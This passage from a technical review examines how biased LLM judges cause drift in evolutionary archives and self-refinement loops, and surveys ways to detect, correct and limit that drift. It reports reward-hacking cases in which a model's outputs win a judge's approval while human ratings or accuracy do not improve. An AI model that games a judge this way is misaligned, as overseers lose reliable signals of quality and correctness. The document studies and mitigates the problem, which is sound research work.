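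Random and systematic errors affect training differently. If a share ε of the verdicts is flipped at random, the expected difference in reward between right and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2ε, but right answers still earn more as long as ε is below one half. The random errors average out over many updates. Training with 10% flips kept essentially the whole gain, while training with the format-only verifier kept 16% to 30% of it.

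An archive averages noise in the judge's scores over many parents and generations, as training does, but each grid cell keeps only its top scorer, as best-of-32 does. Neither averaging nor keeping the top scorer removes a bias in the judge.

The format check is an extreme comparison, though, because it gives no weight to correctness, whereas the judge in the scoring model gives quality ten times the weight of the trait. Format also varied little, since about 94% of the untrained model's answers with the same prompt were already in the right format. This probably explains why selecting on format left accuracy almost unchanged. Selecting for a trait that varied more, and was more common in wrong answers than right ones, could have pushed accuracy below 20.9%.

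### Loops that revise their own work

The closest experiments to a judged archive with human ratings over several rounds use *self-refinement*, in which a model revises a text in response to a judge's comments. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 act as both author and judge and rewrite 23 college application essays five times. Three human annotators per essay rated every version on the same scale.

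The judge's scores rose and stayed high, while the human scores fell at the last rewrite. Both kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were still too high, but the human scores were rising by the end.

A fixed judge bias doesn't explain this result, because another copy of the judge gave scores close to the human ones when it saw each essay without the preceding conversation. The gap also became statistically insignificant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier versions. The author and judge seem to have made the same mistakes because they shared a history. Most archive judges see an item without its revision history, so they resemble the copy that scored close to humans.

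Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a much larger gap on grade-school math. A small Qwen model wrote answers in a format that suppressed its reasoning, judged them without a reference solution, and trained on its own verdicts. After two rounds, its pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed near 20%. In one run, the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers fell from 31 percentage points to 6. This is a Goodhart effect in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, even though accuracy didn't fall.

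The wrong answers that passed became shorter on average, so a preference for length can't be the cause. The errors also weren't specific to one judge, since acceptance of wrong answers rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge, neither of which was used in the training. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the inflation disappeared.

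The gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers, and it was only about 9 points when the model could reason and started at 84% accuracy. These runs changed the model's weights, but Zhou reports the same pattern without training, using best-of-*n* selection on code and competition math.

Repeated rewriting can cause a decline in such a loop even without the judge's influence. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition*, Kim (2026) had a Gemini model convert images of tables to HTML and revise the result seven times using a judge's comments. On financial tables, average similarity to the correct table fell from 0.792 to 0.772, while a more varied set showed no net change. In a control on 99 of the financial tables, the loss was the same size without the judge's comments, so repeated rewriting was enough to cause it. The judge also helped little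 in choosing among the versions, since it gave equal scores to between 37.5% and 49.1% of the pairs of versions that differed.

*Refine-n-Judge* (2025) reports that when a model kept revising its answers without a judge, some later versions were worse than earlier ones. Adding a judge that ended the revisions when quality dropped prevented this. This judge makes only a few decisions per text, so its bias has much less opportunity to accumulate than in an archive where each accepted item can become a parent.

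## Ways to detect and limit the drift

The simplest way to check for drift is to keep a log, because the judge's scores alone can't reveal it. For every new item, a program can record the item's parents, its score, whether it became a parent itself, and traits measured without the judge, such as word count or the number of headings.

In the worked example, the trait's average rises by about 0.08 standard deviations per generation. Detecting a difference of δ standard deviations between two groups with 80% probability, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 15.7/δ² items from each group. A researcher therefore needs about 2,450 items per generation to detect the shift of 0.08 between consecutive generations, but only 25 to detect the shift of 0.8 between generations that are ten apart.

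These samples can show that the average moved, but not whether the judge caused it. Random drift typically moves the average by 0.17 standard deviations in one generation and 0.54 in ten. To rule out random drift, the researcher has to repeat whole runs, some with the judge and some with random selection. Detecting a difference of 0.08 takes about 70 one-generation runs of each kind, and detecting a difference of 0.8 takes eight or nine ten-generation runs of each kind. Both options take similar computation, but only the longer runs test whether the shifts add up over generations.

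A shortcut is to average the selection differentials, which the log contains for every generation. In the worked example the average is 0.099, with a random error of about 0.2 per generation, so about 32 generations of a single run are enough to distinguish it from zero. This method ignores the writer's contribution and counts legitimate selection for quality as well as bias. Logging also misses any trait that nobody recorded.

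### An experiment to separate the causes

A more decisive experiment would add a run with a corrected judge to the random-selection control and neutral chains described earlier, changing only the selection:

| Arm | Which items become parents | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Judged run | Those with the highest scores | The drift to be explained |
| Random selection | The same number, picked at random | Subtracting its drift leaves the judge's whole effect |
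| Corrected judge | Those with the highest scores after subtracting the judge's bonus for the trait | Subtracting its drift leaves the effect of the bias |
| Neutral chains | Every valid rewrite | The writer's pull without the archive's rules |

The researcher would first measure the judge's bonus on matched pairs. The first three arms each have nine runs of ten generations, with 100 candidates per generation, so the experiment needs 27,000 candidates plus the chains.

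People then have to check whether the drift did any harm. They can rate early and late texts that received the same score from the judge, without knowing which generation each came from. If they rate the late texts lower, the judge's scores have inflated. When ratings vary by about one point between texts, detecting a half-point drop takes about 63 texts from each period.

Matching on a noisy score can hide the inflation, however. An early item that scores as high as an average late one was exceptional for its time and probably owes more of its score to luck, so readers will tend to rate it lower than the late one. Researchers can avoid this problem by also drawing random candidates from both periods, before selection, and comparing the rise in average score with the rise in average rating. Luck mostly cancels out in these averages.

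### Correcting the score

If a judge adds a known bonus for a trait, the program can subtract that bonus from the score. When the trait is length, this is called length-controlled scoring. The estimate of the bonus has to be accurate, though. If the judge adds 0.1 for long items and the program subtracts 0.15, the archive will drift toward short items at half the original speed.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of overshoot in reward models. Of the five models tested, an older one favored long answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, penalized long answers and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one.

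Fein and colleagues then found the direction in each model's activations that separates long correct answers from short correct ones, and removed it. When the corrected models picked the best of 64 answers to math problems, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.076 to 0.007. Accuracy rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Other biases were harder to remove. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models preferred that answer 24% to 63% of the time, even on questions they otherwise judged correctly. Removing the direction for agreement also made them less likely to agree with users who were right. The rewards also correlated with how closely a text resembled the writing of particular language models, at about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. Fein and colleagues class this preference among the biases that are hard to correct with simple methods.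 The preference resembles the familiarity bias of an archive's judge, which may therefore be harder to remove than a length bias.

Removing one bias can also speed up the drift caused by another. Suppose a judge gives a bonus of 0.1 each for length and for a confident tone, and the two traits have a correlation of −0.5 because hedging takes words. The net selection for confidence is 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If the program removes the length bonus, net selection for confidence rises to 0.1, and the archive drifts toward confidence twice as fast. Length now falls as fast as it had been rising.

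*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in a small Llama model trained against a reward model. A length penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

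They also prove that no score on a fixed test set can distinguish a successful correction from one that overshoots or strengthens another bias. Telling them apart requires measuring the output that the corrected reward model selects, or the output of a model trained with it, including on traits that the correction didn't target. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough of this evidence. Correcting several traits at once, as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) does for five, leaves fewer biases that could be strengthened, but such a test is still needed.

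A correction can also work on average but fail in the comparisons that matter. Lamparth and colleagues retested a published length correction on five reward models. Across all answers to a set of general requests, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same request, however, four of the corrected models tended to score shorter answers higher. A gridded archive could have the same problem because its items compete within cells, so its designer should estimate the length bonus within cells too.

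### Several judges or several criteria

Averaging the scores of different judges reduces a bias only if their biases differ. The five judges in Soumik's tests had an average length score of +0.18, well below Llama's +0.44. Their average markdown score was still +0.53, because all five were biased in the same direction. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that the internal features linked to formatting transfer between reward models, so judges from different families may share a formatting bias. Averaging two judges that share a bias can speed up drift, because it reduces noise but leaves the bias unchanged. In the worked example, the trait's selection differential would rise from 0.099 to about 0.114.

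Asking one judge the same question several times helps little. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) used a small GPT model to choose among eight answers that GPT-5.2 had written to each of 150 competition math problems. Accuracy was 66.7% with one vote on which answer was better and 69.3% with five. It rose to 82.7% when each of the five votes used a different criterion, such as logical soundness. Guan and Du suggest that repeated votes tend to share the same errors. These results concern accuracy, though, and votes on different criteria could still favor the same trait.

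Separate criteria also let a designer add a counterweight. In the same study, a conciseness criterion with three times the normal weight shortened the chosen math answers by 8% to 16% and reduced the number of correct answers by at most three in any setting. An archive would need a much weaker counterweight, because cutting the length by 10% in every generation would remove about two thirds of it in ten generations.

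*Evolution without an Oracle* splits up the judgment further. In its system, MADE, a model first turns a request into yes-or-no requirements, such as whether a chart has a title. The judge checks each requirement, and an item's fitness is the share it meets. Extra length raises fitness only if it helps the item meet another requirement. Once every item meets all the requirements, they have equal fitness and selection no longer favors any of them.

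On a set of difficult writing instructions, the share of answers that met every requirement rose from 72% for a single attempt to 95% with MADE. The average length fell from 2,025 to 1,987 characters, so the improvement didn't come from longer answers. On software tasks, the share of requirements met rose from 48.5% in the first population to 61.9% after three rounds, compared with 39.9% for the best rival system. But the share of tasks solved completely fell from 3.6% to 1.8%, probably from two tasks to one.

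On a third benchmark, which tests reasoning and other abilities, the average score rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5. Those scores came from MADE's own judge, so they can't show whether the gain was real. Zhao and colleagues also found that the judge gave very similar scores when it rated the same charts repeatedly, which rules out much of the random noise in its scores but doesn't rule out a bias.

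Selecting by checklist also neglects any quality that isn't on the list, as QDAIF's repetitive opinion pieces showed. When a requirement is vague, a judge that favors elaborate writing may still answer "yes" more often for elaborate items.

### Limiting what accumulates

A designer who can't correct the judge can still limit how much its bias shifts the archive. One way is to make the trait the judge favors a grid axis. This works for any trait that a program can measure, but it leaves fewer candidates for each cell. For example, dividing each of 20 genres into five length intervals makes 100 cells, so a run of 2,000 texts gives each cell about 20 candidates instead of 100.

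Scoring the elites again before each duel would probably speed up drift, since it removes the lucky scores that keep newcomers out.

Another option is to keep using the human-written seeds as parents. QDAIF used them only to start the grid, and that alone raised readers' ratings a good deal. Making seeds a tenth of the parents in every generation has the same effect as a writer that moves each item a tenth of the way back to the seeds' average. The trait then stops drifting about 0.9 standard deviations from that average, whereas in the worked example it reaches 4 after 50 generations. But the seeds also limit quality, which levels off about 9 standard deviations above theirs instead of continuing to rise.

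Adding new human-written items as references has a similar effect and brings in more variety. These items have to bypass the judge, because it would often rank them below items already selected to match its preferences. Wei and colleagues' theorem about mixing in real data applies to retrained models, so it doesn't determine how many human-written items an archive needs.

The designer can also change the judge during the run. Alternating between two judges with opposite biases moves the trait back and forth, but alternating has no effect on the drift if the judges share a bias. In a gridded archive, the new judge also has to rescore the elites. Otherwise, new candidates will still be compared against the old judge's scores.

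### When to stop

A simple rule is to end the run when the trait leaves the range in which people have checked the judge. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, propose a rule with a statistical guarantee. In their setting, a generator proposes one item per round and a cheap verifier scores it. A more expensive test could show whether the item is right, but the loop doesn't use it. The user sets a limit α on the expected share of wrong items among those the rule accepts. The method works as follows:

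1. Collect past runs of the same loop, and use the expensive test to label every proposal right or wrong.
2. In each round of a new run, estimate how much more typical the recent scores are of right proposals than of wrong ones. Call this ratio *L*. Calculate it also for the *N* past proposals that were wrong in the same round.
3. Calculate the proposal's *e-value*, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the proposal is wrong: *e* = (*N* + 1) × *L* / (*L* + the sum of the *N* past ratios).
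4. Accept the proposal if *e* reaches a threshold, and stop after the desired number of acceptances.

For example, if 99 past wrong proposals have an average ratio of 1 and the new proposal has a ratio of 20, then *e* = 100 × 20/119 ≈ 17. With 50 rounds and a limit of 10%, the basic threshold for a single acceptance is 50/0.1 = 500, because each round is another chance to accept a wrong item. This threshold is very strict, so the method uses a second set of labeled runs to lower it as far as the limit allows.

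The rule is useful when a verifier gets worse during a run because it compares each score with scores from the same round of past runs. If those runs show that late high scores were often wrong, a high score can count as strong evidence in round 5 but weak evidence in round 45.

Hegazy and colleagues tested this with a verifier designed to drift from the truth. The generator moved around a plane containing ten points on a circle, one of which was the hidden target. A proposal was correct if it lay closer to the target than to any other point. The verifier at first gave a score bonus near the target, but over 50 rounds it shifted this bonus to a neighboring point. With 600 labeled past runs and a limit of 10%, the average share of false acceptances was 8.2%.

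An archive of stories could rarely meet the method's requirements. People would have to make 30,000 judgments to label 600 runs of 50 rounds. The guarantee also assumes that the new run comes from the same distribution as the past ones, so a new judge or writer would require new labels. Hegazy and colleagues leave branching searches, which include most archives, to future work. The rule only limits how many wrong items the user accepts because of the drift, and doesn't reduce the drift itself.

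### Judges that change with the search

A fixed judge becomes less useful once most items satisfy it, and several systems from 2026 change the evaluator as the search proceeds. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes an evaluator that learns to write new yes-or-no criteria in each round and is rewarded for criteria that split the current answers. This could increase the drift in a stalled archive, where the items differ mostly in the trait, because a criterion that splits them may only measure the trait. DynamicRubric also uses a ranking signal to train the evaluator on which differences matter, so the effect on drift depends largely on whether that signal has the same bias.

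*EvoRubrics* (2026) rewards new criteria that resemble human-written ones in meaning. This should keep the evaluator from drifting far as its criteria change, but a judge model scores the resemblance, and another version of the system works without human criteria.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier—Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks*, test each new evaluator before adopting it. Each test pair contains an answer and a copy of it with one flaw added, such as an omission, an unsupported claim or irrelevant material. A new evaluator has to do better than the current one on the kind of flaw where it is weakest. It also has to win more held-out pairs than it loses, without getting much worse on any kind of flaw. The pairs with irrelevant material should help catch an evaluator that rewards padding.

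A separate judge compared the system's answers to a set of difficult user requests with the same model's unrevised answers. It preferred the system's answers 58.3% of the time when the evaluator could change and 56.6% when the evaluator stayed fixed. The difference is small, and the judge came from the same Qwen family as the writer and the evaluator, so it may share their biases. Xu and colleagues warn that an evaluator of this kind can reinforce its own errors or biases.

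Changing the evaluator reduces accumulated bias only to the extent that successive versions have different biases. Suppose it changes every ten generations, and each version has a bias of 0.1 in a random direction, which moves the trait by 0.79 standard deviations. Over 50 generations, the five versions would typically move the trait by 0.79 × √5 ≈ 1.8 standard deviations, instead of 4 with a fixed evaluator. If every version gets the same bias from the pairs, criteria or rankings that guide the changes, the trait still moves by 4. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) allows evaluator changes only between long stretches of search. In an archive, that would make it easier to see in the log whether a trait changed direction when the evaluator changed.

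### People also have stable tastes

Using people as judges wouldn't necessarily prevent drift. An editor with a slight preference for long stories would make an archive's stories longer, just as a language model with the same preference would. DarwinTunes showed how much listeners' preferences can change a population of music.

Using a different human reader in each generation can limit the drift because readers' tastes differ, whereas copies of a judge all share the same taste. Suppose readers' preferences for length average out to zero, but a typical reader adds or subtracts 0.3 points per standard deviation of length. If one such reader chose the parents for 50 generations, the average length would move by about 12 standard deviations. With a new reader in each generation, the shifts would go in random directions and typically add up to about 1.6 standard deviations, apart from ordinary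 random drift.

Switching readers doesn't cancel a taste that most of them share. But if the archive is meant for those readers, the judge should predict their shared taste, and only the judge's departure from it is a bias. Soumik's annotators slightly preferred markdown, which would justify some drift toward formatting, but four of the five judges would cause more drift than that.
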